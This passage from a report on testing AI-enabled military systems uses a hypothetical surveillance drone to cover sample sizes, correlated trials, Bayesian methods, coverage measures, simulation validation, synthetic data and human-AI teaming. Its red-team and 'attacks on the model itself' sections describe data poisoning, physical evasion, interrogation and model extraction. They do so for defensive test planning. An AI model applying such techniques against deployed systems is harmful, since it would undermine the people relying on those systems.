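The simplest formula for sample size applies when a plan requires the system to succeed in every trial. Let *R* be the required reliability, meaning the lowest acceptable chance of success in one trial. A system whose reliability is only just below *R* has a chance of almost *R*ⁿ of succeeding in *n* independent trials. To have confidence *C* in the result, planners need that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*:

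*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

To show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, the system has to succeed in all of 29 trials, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) is 28.4, which rounds up to 29. A similar calculation gives the number of trials needed if the plan allows one failure.

| Required reliability | Trials at 95% confidence, no failures allowed | Trials at 95% confidence, one failure allowed |
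|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to distance. If the highest tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is one event per 100,000 kilometres, a car has to drive about 300,000 kilometres without such an event to pass at 95% confidence.

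The rule suits failures that should be very rare. One requirement for the invented drone was that the unit must never entirely miss a column of ten or more vehicles. If each of the 48 planned patrols included one such column and the unit missed none, testers could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than one such column in 16.

A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99% would fail the 29-trial test about a quarter of the time. If planners instead allowed one failure in 46 trials, that system would pass 92% of the time, and the risk of accepting a bad one would be about the same. Planners should decide how many failures to allow before the test, while they can still budget for the extra 17 trials.

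### What the rule assumes

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and testers sample conditions in the proportions that will occur in service. All three assumptions are doubtful for learned models.

Independence fails when one failure makes another more likely. A detector that does not recognise a certain camouflage net may miss every tank under that net, and consecutive decisions about the same scene tend to be right or wrong together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this with a model in which *x* is the overall failure rate and *λ* is the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then

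(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x* / (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table applies their formula to a system that fails 10% of the time.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 29 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 5% | 29 |
| 50% | 18% | 52 |
| 90% | 66% | 260 |

In the extreme case, where every failure leads to another, the system would pass 90% of the time however many trials testers ran. Testers can make trials less dependent on each other by spreading them over different days, places and vehicles. But in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider independence "only approximate, at best" for the software that monitors a self-driving car, because one decision affects the next.

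If developers retrain the model after trial 20, nine more successes do not complete a set of 29, because the first 20 trials tested a different model. A team that ran one trial a day on a model updated monthly could never reach 299 trials on one version.

The last assumption requires an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in service, much as the drone's mission profile does for types of patrol. But an enemy can change the mix of inputs after testing, so testers cannot reliably sample from what the system will face.

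### What repeated runs are worth

Testers often run each scenario several times, because setting one up takes longer than running it. The extra results are useful, but less so than the same number from new scenarios. Some scenarios are harder than others, and repeating a hard one does not show how many other hard ones exist.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If *ρ* is 1, every repeat of a scenario gives the same result. If it is 0, knowing the scenario does not help to predict the result. With *k* scenarios run *r* times each, and a variance of *σ*² for a single result, the variance of the average is

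*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*r*] / *k*.

Repeats reduce only the second term in the brackets. An average of *m* independent trials would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*, so the whole test is worth

*m* = *kr* / [1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*]

independent trials. Thirty scenarios run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55. More repeats would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed *k*/*ρ*, which is 60 here. Three hundred different scenarios run once each would be worth 300.

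The same formula gives the margin of error for the drone's 77% reporting rate over 48 patrols, each of which passes ten vehicles. The margin was 4 points if all 480 results were independent and 12 if the drone reported either all or none of the vehicles on each patrol. With a correlation of 0.3 between vehicles on the same patrol, the 480 results provide as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin is about 7 points.

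Measured correlations can be much higher. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The correlations between repeated runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and on average a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Treating every run as independent would have made the margins of error for predicting performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin by only 14% compared with a single run. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each answer ten times, and the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. These figures come from text and code tasks, so planners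 should measure the correlation for their own system.

Whether to buy repeats depends on what they cost. If setting up a scenario costs *s* and each run costs *t*, the most precise test for a given budget runs each scenario about

*r* = √[(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* × *s*/*t*]

times. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, a scenario takes nine hours to set up and one hour to run, and the team has 300 hours. The formula gives three runs each. The team could then afford 25 scenarios, worth about 38 independent trials. Thirty scenarios run once would be worth 30, and 15 scenarios run ten times would be worth only 27.

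Planners still need some repeats to estimate the correlation, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem. Repeats are also the right choice when the question is about one scenario, such as whether a truck reliably stops for a child in a given spot. They are usually wasted when a detector with fixed parameters processes stored images.

### Using evidence from before the test

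Bayesian methods let testers use what they already know, which can reduce the number of new trials needed. Testers express their initial beliefs about the system's reliability as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it as results arrive. If they begin by treating all reliabilities from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after *n* successes and no failures the probability that reliability exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This probability reaches 95% after 28 successes. If the contractor has already run 20 successful trials and testers count them in full, they need only eight more successes.

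The saving appeals to programmes that want to field systems quickly. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes work for DOT&E on Bayesian methods that combine operational results with those from contractor, developmental and live-fire tests and from simulations. But the method can also bias the final judgement if the contractor tested in favourable conditions. Suppose the 20 flights took place on clear days, and the drone's true reliability in service is 80%. It would have a 17% chance of passing the eight remaining trials, compared with about 0.2% for passing 28 government trials. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the contractor's flights less weight. If they counted each flight as half a trial, for example, they would need 18 new successes. But they cannot tell from the contractor's results alone how much weight to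 give them.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much a convenient prior can inflate confidence in a system. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Suppose testers are 60% sure before the test that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and they want to claim that it fails less than 10% of the time. In the worst case, they need 27 successes in a row to be 95% confident in that claim. If they were only 30% sure at the start, they would need 40. The required number of successes still depends on the testers' initial judgement, but the method makes that judgement explicit.

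Salako and Zhao found that a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence. When they gave imaginary assessors a 5% suspicion that successes tended to cluster, conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. After enough perfect results, the assessor has to consider that the trials may have been too easy or that the scoring missed failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same effect. A test team with 500 perfect results should therefore check its scoring and its choice of conditions before running another 500.

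The records also have to show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad examined logs that recorded when a driving monitor was wrong but not whether it had raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they tried to use them cautiously. For the drone, a record of "four errors in 50,000 decisions" is inadequate unless it also shows whether the drone mistook tractors for tanks or failed to report real tanks.

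### The manual's two measures of adequacy

None of these calculations shows whether the tests used the right conditions. The two example measures in the Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems might help.

Analysts can compare the test data with the training data by converting each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, then measuring how far each test image lies from its nearest training image. If the distances are tiny, the test may show only that the model has memorized its training images. The manual refers to the "degree of similarity or dissimilarity" without stating which is desirable, so planners should use the expected distance in service as their target. Suppose recent footage from the area where the drone will fly has an average distance of 5. Test images that average 2 are too similar to the training data. If they averaged 9, many of them would probably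 be unusual images that the drone will never encounter.

The other measure is the share of feature combinations found in operations that also appear in the test data. If footage from the area contains 200 pairs of conditions, such as nets at dusk, and the test contains 170 of them, coverage is 85%. The missing 30 pairs might make up 1% of the footage or half of it, so planners should also calculate coverage weighted by frequency. Even full coverage shows only that each pair appeared at least once, not that the system handled it well. For a new weapon, footage from real operations may not exist.

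Lanus and colleagues saw performance drop when a model moved between regions, which is weak evidence that the second measure matters. But it is one case, and it does not establish what percentage would be enough. According to the manual, the independent test dataset should also become more comprehensive over time, and planners should define that growth in advance. A coverage figure from the first test may therefore be out of date by the next one.

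### Coverage inside a neural network

For ordinary software, testers often measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a line that no test has reached could contain any mistake. Researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks, which are built from units called neurons that each compute a number from their inputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2017 measure called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold in at least one test. Later versions divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Another family of measures, surprise coverage, is based on how far the network's internal response to a test lies from its responses to training data.

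The analogy with code is weak because most neurons have no specified function. A test that runs a line of code can show whether the line does what the programmer intended, but activating such a neuron does not show that anything works.

Experiments on coverage have mostly been discouraging. An early study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), stated its result in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage scores with the number of faults each test set revealed, and concluded that coverage was "not a good indicator of fault detection". One form of surprise coverage had no statistically significant correlation with faults in any of the datasets or models tested.

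Kim and colleagues found more basic problems in a leading recent measure, neural coverage, which uses the spread of neurons' outputs. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, a variance of 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though the testers have run more tests. The measure's designers avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell what share of the testing they have finished.

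Measures based on input variety have done better. Kim and colleagues cite a strong correlation between fault detection and input domain coverage, which checks combinations of input features rather than neurons. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared 15 ways of selecting test inputs across 13 networks and five kinds of shift away from the training data. Methods that favoured diverse inputs estimated a model's accuracy better than methods designed for that purpose. This supports using diversity to choose a test set of a given size, but does not show how large the set needs to be.

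These laboratory results do not show that any of the scores predicts failures in a fielded military system. Even repeating the laboratory work can be difficult. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi and Abreu (2024) tried to reproduce several methods for judging whether a network is reliable in use. They had trouble running the methods on the original material and more trouble on anything else. *ADEPT* (Burnham, 2026) describes the software for adequacy measures as highly fragmented and offers a single tool for running the main measures, which should at least make comparisons easier.

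### Why no stopping rule has won acceptance

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) points out that a team could reach 100% on some coverage measure and still not know how often its vehicle would crash. Coverage counts the conditions testers have tried. To estimate risk, they also need to know the failure rate in each condition and how often each condition occurs in service. Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a statistical question. Disagreement about any of these prevents a general rule for how much testing is enough. According to GAO, the Pentagon planned as of March 2026 to revise its test policies by the end of the year, but the recommendation that led to this work is about iterative testing, not about defining adequate testing.

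Researchers and programmes have approached stopping in several ways:

| Stop when | What planners need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The highest plausible failure rate falls below an accepted level | An operational profile and an accepted level of risk | The number of trials may be unaffordable |
| Another test would cost more than the information is worth | The chance that it changes a decision or finds a fault, and the value of each | The values are largely guesses |
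| The money or range time runs out | A budget | The evidence may not support the decision |

Zhao and colleagues favour stopping by risk. Only this rule answers the commander's question directly, but it can require a very large number of trials. Salako and Zhao cite a protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 trials without a failure. Testers could feed that many simulated demands to a computer, but they could not realistically fly 46,000 patrols.

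To stop by expected information, a team considers whether further tests could change the decision. Suppose the army will use the drone in woodland only if the unit succeeds on at least 20 of 24 woodland patrols. If it has succeeded on 11 of the first 18, it can no longer pass, and the team should use the last six patrols to investigate the failures. If it has succeeded on 14, it must succeed on all six remaining patrols, which has about a 22% chance at its current success rate. If permission to use the drone in woodland were worth $1 million to the army and six patrols cost $120,000, the expected benefit of $220,000 would justify flying them. However, the $1 million estimate is unreliable because nobody can accurately price an ambush that the brigade avoids.

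*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the search for faults. People label images one at a time, starting with those on which the model is least confident. The program stops the search when the recent rate of faults falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. If finding a fault is worth the cost of 20 labels, the threshold is 5%. The program estimates the rate from the last 20 images, so at this threshold it stops after the model gives 20 correct answers in a row. By the zero-failure rule, 20 correct answers on randomly chosen images would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below 14%.

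Shen and colleagues compared this rule with more patient ones on a set of 10,000 images, of which the model got 1,196 wrong:

| Stopping rule | Images labelled | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent fault rate below 5% | 23.5% | 21% |
| 50 correct answers in a row | 32.9% | 10% |
| 100 correct answers in a row | 56.1% | 1% |
| 90% confidence that the rate is below 5% | 60.3% | 1% |

Even by their own valuation, waiting for 50 correct answers gave a better return than the main rule. Counting the missed faults also understates how much they matter. The program starts with the least confident answers, so the model was at least as confident in every case where a fault was missed as in the cases people checked. If the army let the drone send its most confident detections straight to the commander, no analyst would catch those errors.

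A falling rate of discovery is also a poor guide to the remaining danger. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers could fix hundreds of these with almost no effect on safety and still miss one fault that causes frequent failures.

Money and range time usually limit how much testing is done. That is defensible if planners work out beforehand what a test within those limits can show. Forty-eight patrols could support a claim that the drone's unit finds 94% of columns, provided the assumptions hold, but a claim of 99% would take 299 patrols. If the commander needs 99%, the official who decides on fielding should know before the first flight that the planned test cannot support that claim. The army could then pay for more patrols, make up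 the difference with other evidence, or keep a second means of watching for columns wherever it uses the drone.

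## Test data, simulation and battlefield realism

These sample-size calculations assume that the trials resemble the conditions the system will meet in service. Testers can seldom reproduce combat conditions, so they measure the system on a range, in a simulator or on stored images, then have to judge how far the results apply to a war. A test is representative of combat for a given question if the factors that affect the answer are the same in both.

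### What a test must share with combat

A flight over a desert range may be a fair way to measure how long an analyst takes to dismiss a false alert from the hypothetical drone, but it would be a poor test of whether the drone's model can find tanks in a Baltic forest.

Analysts can reweight the results if a test includes too few woodland patrols, but they cannot correct for test woodland that differs from the enemy's in a way that affects the model. For example, if the unit reports 60% of vehicles in a pine plantation but would report only 40% in the mixed forest where the enemy is waiting, reweighting the test results would not reveal the difference.

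Nobody has a complete list of what a learned model responds to, so testers have to make the test resemble combat even in details that seem unimportant.

### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems divides a programme's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on it | Developer and testers |
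| Validation | The developer checks how well the model is learning and adjusts the training settings | Developer and testers |
| Test | Developer and testers assess the finished model | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | The test agency judges how the model would perform in operations | Test agency and its trusted agent, but not the developer |

The trusted agent helps the test agency build, maintain and withhold the data. The independent set must share no items with the others. It must draw on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

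Data withheld for testing may still not represent the conditions a system will face in use. According to DOD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, and may give part of that to outside testers as an independent set. If the drone's model had learned to recognise tanks by their fresh tracks, it would also do well on withheld images from the same filming. The test agency therefore needs some footage that the contractor did not collect.

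That footage can be hard to get. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military datasets are often small and sensitive, because many scenes show rare events or restricted equipment, and that public sources offer little variety.

### How leakage inflates scores

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during development. Suppose the contractor films 100 tanks for a minute each, then sorts the frames at random into training and test sets. Almost every test frame will closely resemble a training frame of the same tank, even though no frame is in both sets. If the model detects 98% of the tanks in its training data and 75% of new ones, it will score about 98%. Even if only 40% of the test images showed tanks from the training data, it would score 84% and appear to meet an 80% standard. To prevent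 this, the contractor should put all footage from a given flight, place or vehicle into the same set.

Developers can also cause leakage by using the same test set repeatedly. Suppose they build 20 versions of a model, each of which would detect 80% of vehicles in the long run, and score them on 400 images with one vehicle each. The scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will average nearly 84%. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which usually reduces this overestimate but doesn't eliminate it. The test agency can avoid it by scoring only the version the developer has chosen, on data not used to make the choice.

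The independent test set can also lose its value over time. If the agency tells the contractor which images the model missed, the contractor can fix those cases without improving the model generally. But if the agency reveals nothing, engineers won't know what to fix. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to name the conditions that caused errors, provide fresh examples of them, and replace part of the test set before the next round.

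### Live, virtual and constructive testing

In live testing, real people operate real equipment. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment, and in constructive testing, a computer simulates both. Soldiers might fly the invented drone over real tanks in a live test, an analyst might search computer-generated video from it in a virtual test, and a constructive simulation might move an enemy brigade across a map.

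Testers can combine these methods. An army that can borrow only six tanks could fly the drone over them and add 40 simulated tanks to the video to test whether the analyst can keep up. The manual tells testers to combine live systems with simulation so that they can safely explore failures and degraded conditions.

Teams usually begin with cheap simulations and move to more realistic tests. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, describes a sequence of software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and system-in-the-loop tests, followed by real-world trials. The drone's model might first run on an ordinary computer, then on the drone's own processor, then on a complete drone on a bench receiving simulated video. DOD's guidebook recommends running the system's actual software in the most realistic simulations, because a substitute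 could hide important failures.

### Validating a simulation for a stated use

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three checks on a simulation. Verification establishes that programmers have built it correctly, and validation establishes that it represents the real world accurately. Accreditation is the official decision that it is suitable for a specific purpose. A simulator that is good enough to measure the drone analyst's workload may be useless for measuring how well the model detects tanks.

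*DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the rules for simulations whose results replace live data that an operational test requires. The operational test agency accredits the simulation, normally before the runs whose results will be used. At the start of the process, the agency must set the acceptance criteria, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate.

For the drone, planners might plan to use the simulator to estimate detection rates over woodland by day and at dusk, and require its estimates to be within 5 percentage points of the live rates. They would then use it to predict the results of some flights, fly them and compare the results. If the predictions were too inaccurate, engineers could improve the simulator with the new data, but they would need more flights to check the improved version. The manual does not allow them to validate a simulation with data they used to build or adjust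 it.

A common mistake is to accept a simulator because a statistical test found no significant difference between simulated and live results. Suppose the model detects 85% of tanks in thousands of simulated runs and 15 out of 20 (75%) in live flights. The difference is not significant, because a true rate of 85% would produce 15 or fewer detections about 17% of the time. But the live results are compatible with any true rate from about 51% to 91%, so the comparison had little chance of revealing a bad simulator. Measuring the live rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 200 independent trials. The guidebook therefore treats such tests as an aid to the accreditation decision and advises officials to also consider the uncertainty across the whole intended use.

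Matching averages can also hide differences in which scenes the model fails on. Suppose testers recreate 100 live scenes in the simulator, each with one tank, and the model detects 80 tanks in each version. If it detects the same 80, the simulator is good at showing which scenes are hard. If it detects only 64 of the tanks in both versions, the agreement is no better than chance (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), and engineers could not use the simulator to predict which failures to expect in the field.

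The manual allows testers to extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge when no live data exist, but warns that the lack of data may prevent accreditation. Engineers can use battery chemistry to estimate how long the drone will fly in the cold, but they have no comparable law for predicting how its model will perform in snow.

### Why rendering details matter

A rendered image can look convincing to a person but differ from a photograph in ways that affect a model. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem for the Dutch and Swedish defence research organisations. It cites evidence that synthetic images tend to vary less in their high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, probably because their textures are less varied. A person looking for a tank would ignore slightly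 smooth grass, but a model that had learned to use fine texture might find the tank easier to detect against it, or fail to recognise a tank whose own surface was too smooth.

DOD's guidebook adds that errors in the timing of simulated sensor inputs can change a system's behaviour. Engineers often know which simplifications are safe when they simulate a conventional system, but with a learned model they may find out only by comparing simulated and live results.

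Most research on the gap between simulated and real data is about training models, and its lessons may not apply to testing. Hofmeijer and colleagues report several studies in which adding variety to synthetic training images helped more than making them realistic. Variety can be enough for training because the model needs to learn features that work in many settings. A test set also has to be as difficult as real scenes, or the score will be wrong. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) lists the usual remedies as mixing real images into the training data and fine-tuning on real images. These can improve the model, but they don't make the simulator a better test.

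### Whether synthetic tests pick the right detector

Even if scores on synthetic data are wrong, they might still show which of several models is best. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined this in two civilian cases using images taken from drones.

In one study, four AI systems looked for debris on roads. The researchers used an image generator to edit real drone footage into 200 synthetic images, then compared the systems' results on these with their results on 76 real images. All four systems did worse on the synthetic images, mainly because they raised more false alarms. One went from about 2 false detections per image to 10. But the systems ranked in the same order on both sets, and the best was so far ahead that it came first every time the researchers resampled the data.

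In the other case, four detectors looked for people and vehicles in 1,610 real images and 446 synthetic ones. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects missed objects, false detections and how accurately the detector locates each object:

| Detector | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
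| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

This time all four detectors did better on the synthetic images, and the one that did best on real images came last on synthetic ones. The scores on real images are so close that the order might change with another sample, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate margins of error for this case. But a buyer who saw only the synthetic scores would have concluded that RF-DETR was far better than Faster R-CNN, when the real images showed almost no difference. The two sets also showed different kinds of scene, so the change in ranking may not be due only to the use of synthetic images.

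The researchers separately compared the synthetic images with real ones from the same five kinds of scene. In three of the five, about 1% or fewer of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real objects. A similar bias would be serious in a military test, because a distant tank fills very little of the image. Planners can check for it before the test by comparing object sizes in synthetic images with those in real footage.

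### Combining evidence of different fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately a test represents the system and its surroundings. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* shows how a programme might organise evidence from tests of different fidelity, using the example of a system that finds people and vehicles in drone video. One part of the software detects objects, another tracks them from frame to frame, and a third plots their positions on a map.

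The researchers varied fidelity in several ways. For detecting people, they used the original video and two blurred versions. For vehicles, they used one drone with a low-resolution camera and another with a better camera and better viewing angles. They also used video games as simulations alongside footage of real combat. A map of the detector's errors showed that most missed or wrong detections were near the edges of the image. A contractor could share such a map with government testers without handing over its proprietary data, and the testers could then fly so that some vehicles crossed the edge of the image.

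The paper recommends that programmes summarise early test data, document the fidelity of each model, work out how results at different levels relate, and combine those results. It gives no scores for how well one level predicts another, and says that methods for combining results still need adapting to AI. The blurred videos can show how sensitive the detector is to image quality, but not how it would perform in another place, because all three versions show the same scenes.

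One simple way to combine results is to use live flights to correct the simulator:

corrected rate = simulated rate + average difference between live and simulated results in matched scenes.

Suppose the drone's model detects 85% of vehicles in 5,000 simulated scenes with one vehicle each. Testers fly 50 scenes with the same mix of conditions and recreate them in the simulator. The model detects 38 vehicles live and 43 in the simulator, which is therefore 10 percentage points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 75%. Its precision depends on how often the matched results agree:

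| Evidence | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 live scenes alone | 12 points |
| Live and simulated scenes, with different results in 5 of the 50 pairs | 8 points |
| Live and simulated scenes, with different results in 15 of the 50 pairs | 15 points |

Testers need fewer live flights when the simulator agrees well with live results. If it agrees poorly, using it makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it would. Analysts can give a poor simulator less weight, but then they gain little from it. The correction also applies only to conditions in the matched scenes. If none of the 50 flights took place in snow, testers don't know how much the simulator overstates performance in snow.

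### The case for synthetic data and its limits

Synthetic data are most useful for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. An army cannot safely fly a drone through live artillery fire 500 times, and may not own enough tanks to form a large column. With synthetic data, testers can also change one condition at a time, for example by adding snow to an otherwise identical scene, which they cannot do on a range. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which synthetic test data gave better estimates of performance for groups with few real examples.

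The main objection to synthetic tests is that they contain only what their designers thought to include. If the designers model three kinds of camouflage net, a drone can pass without anyone learning how it handles a fourth.

This objection is much stronger against a pass than against a failure. If the drone misses a simulated tank beside a burning building, testers can try to recreate the scene on the range. If it misses the real tank too, the fault is real. A pass is reliable evidence only if the simulator included everything that matters. Planners should use synthetic data freely to search for faults but be much more cautious about using it to show that the system meets a requirement. Where live testing is impossible, the official who decides on fielding should see the synthetic results separately, with the assumptions behind them.

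Comparing live and synthetic results can sometimes expose an assumption. If the simulator's designers forgot to include tank tracks, a model that relied on them would detect far more tanks on the range than in the simulator. Engineers might discover why if they investigated the gap instead of adjusting the simulator until the results matched.

Synthetic data can also cause leakage. The manual allows both the training data and the independent test data to include synthetic images. If the same generator produced the synthetic images in both sets, the model could score well by recognising the generator's artefacts, even if the sets had no images in common. The test agency should use a different generator or rely on real images.

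DOD's guidebook suggests comparing synthetic and real data using principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. A clear difference is a warning, but similar results are only mildly reassuring, because the model may depend on a feature that varies little, which the analysis can miss. When DOD published the guidebook in February 2025, there was no official guidance for validating and accrediting synthetic data.

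### Eight Marines and a learned detector

Squad X was a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *Squad X*, the programme's technologies were meant to make a squad more aware of its surroundings. One of them was a system for detecting people approaching the squad.

*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, recounts an episode from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide data. On the seventh, they tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. According to Phil Root, a DARPA official whom Scharre quotes, none of the eight Marines was detected.

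The story comes from an official's recollection, not a published test report, and Scharre cautioned that it did not show what AI could do by 2023. It is still a good example of unrepresentative data, because the Marines had no reason to hide until the seventh day, and once they did, their behaviour no longer resembled the training data.

A test plan could have prepared for this with little effort. Before the game, testers could have recorded some Marines crawling, rolling or carrying large objects, and kept the recordings out of the training data. On the seventh day, they could have had others walk up normally to confirm that the detector was still working. A human sentry watching the same video would have provided a baseline, showing whether a person would notice a Marine disguised as a fir tree crossing the field.

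The plan should also have included a second game, with different Marines, after engineers had retrained the model. If engineers add cardboard boxes to the training data and the same team returns with the same boxes, a good result shows only that the model has learned about boxes.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Testers can measure how hard it is to find a deception that works by giving an opposing team, often called a red team, a fixed amount of time, materials and information, and letting it try to beat the system in any way it likes. They cannot estimate how often an enemy's next deception will work, because no past dataset contains it.

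Suppose two versions of the hypothetical drone each detect 80% of vehicles under standard camouflage nets. A red team defeats the first in an afternoon with painted tarpaulins, but needs three weeks and a copy of its AI model to defeat the second. A test with a fixed list of deceptions would rate the two equally, but the army should prefer the second.

When a red team deceives the system, testers should repeat the deception in controlled trials to measure how reliably it works. A tarpaulin that hides nine tanks out of ten is a different problem from a single undetected approach that succeeded by luck in fog. The red team may invent new deceptions after the test plan is written, so the plan should reserve some flights for them.

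If a red team finds no weaknesses, that is weak evidence that none exist. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness, one team will miss it 70% of the time, while five teams working independently will all miss it only 17% of the time. Teams with different backgrounds, such as infantry, engineers and camouflage specialists, are more likely to try different ideas.

### Attacks on the model itself

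The manual requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to cover four kinds of attack on the model: data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction.

An attacker might poison a drone's training data with images that teach the model to ignore any vehicle with a particular marking. Ordinary tests would not reveal this if no test image contained the marking. Testers can instead add harmless, known alterations to a copy of the training data and see whether the developer's checks detect them.

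Researchers can often evade detection by making small changes to a stored image, but an enemy without access to the video feed has to paint or cover a real vehicle. The disguise must work from many angles, in changing light and under mud. Testers should therefore try the most successful computer-designed patterns on real vehicles before concluding that an enemy could use them.

Interrogation means querying a model to learn how it behaves. In extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers, or captured equipment, to copy the model or recover information about its training data. An enemy with a good copy could practise evasion in private. The manual's glossary defines "extraction" only as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, not as an attack, so the test plan should include its own definition.

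Results from all these tests depend on what the attacker knows and can do. An attack is called black-box if the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if the attacker also knows its internal workings. A plan for the drone might define three levels:

| What the enemy is assumed to have | What the red team receives |
|---|---|
| Sightings of the drone in flight | Public information and vehicles to disguise, but no news of which ones the drone detects |
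| A captured drone | A working drone and two weeks to try inputs and observe the alerts |
| A copy of the model and some training data | The model, the data and help from AI specialists |

Testing at the third level usually finds the most faults for the effort, so it suits developmental testing. It may exaggerate the danger if the enemy is unlikely to obtain the model. But an army that flies drones over enemy territory will probably lose some, so a plan limited to the first level could be out of date within days of the first crash. Intelligence staff should help choose the level, and testers should report it with the result. If testers report that "the red team failed to hide a vehicle in ten days without a captured drone", a commander can see that the result assumes the enemy has not captured a drone, and that losing one would be a reason to test again.

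## Testing operators and AI together

A brigade commander acts on what an analyst reports, so testers usually have to judge the analyst and the model together. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has focused on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators.

### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose the invented drone's model detects 95% of armoured vehicles, and analysts who watch the video without alerts find 72%. With these same two scores, the share that an analyst and the model find together depends on how the analyst uses the alerts. An analyst who accepted every correct alert and still searched the rest of the video as carefully as before would find 98.6% of the vehicles, assuming the analyst's errors were unrelated to the model's. An analyst who looked only where the model raised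 an alert, and rejected one correct alert in ten, would find 85.5%. If that analyst grew tired of false alerts and rejected three correct ones in ten, the figure would fall to 66.5%, which is lower than for analysts without AI.

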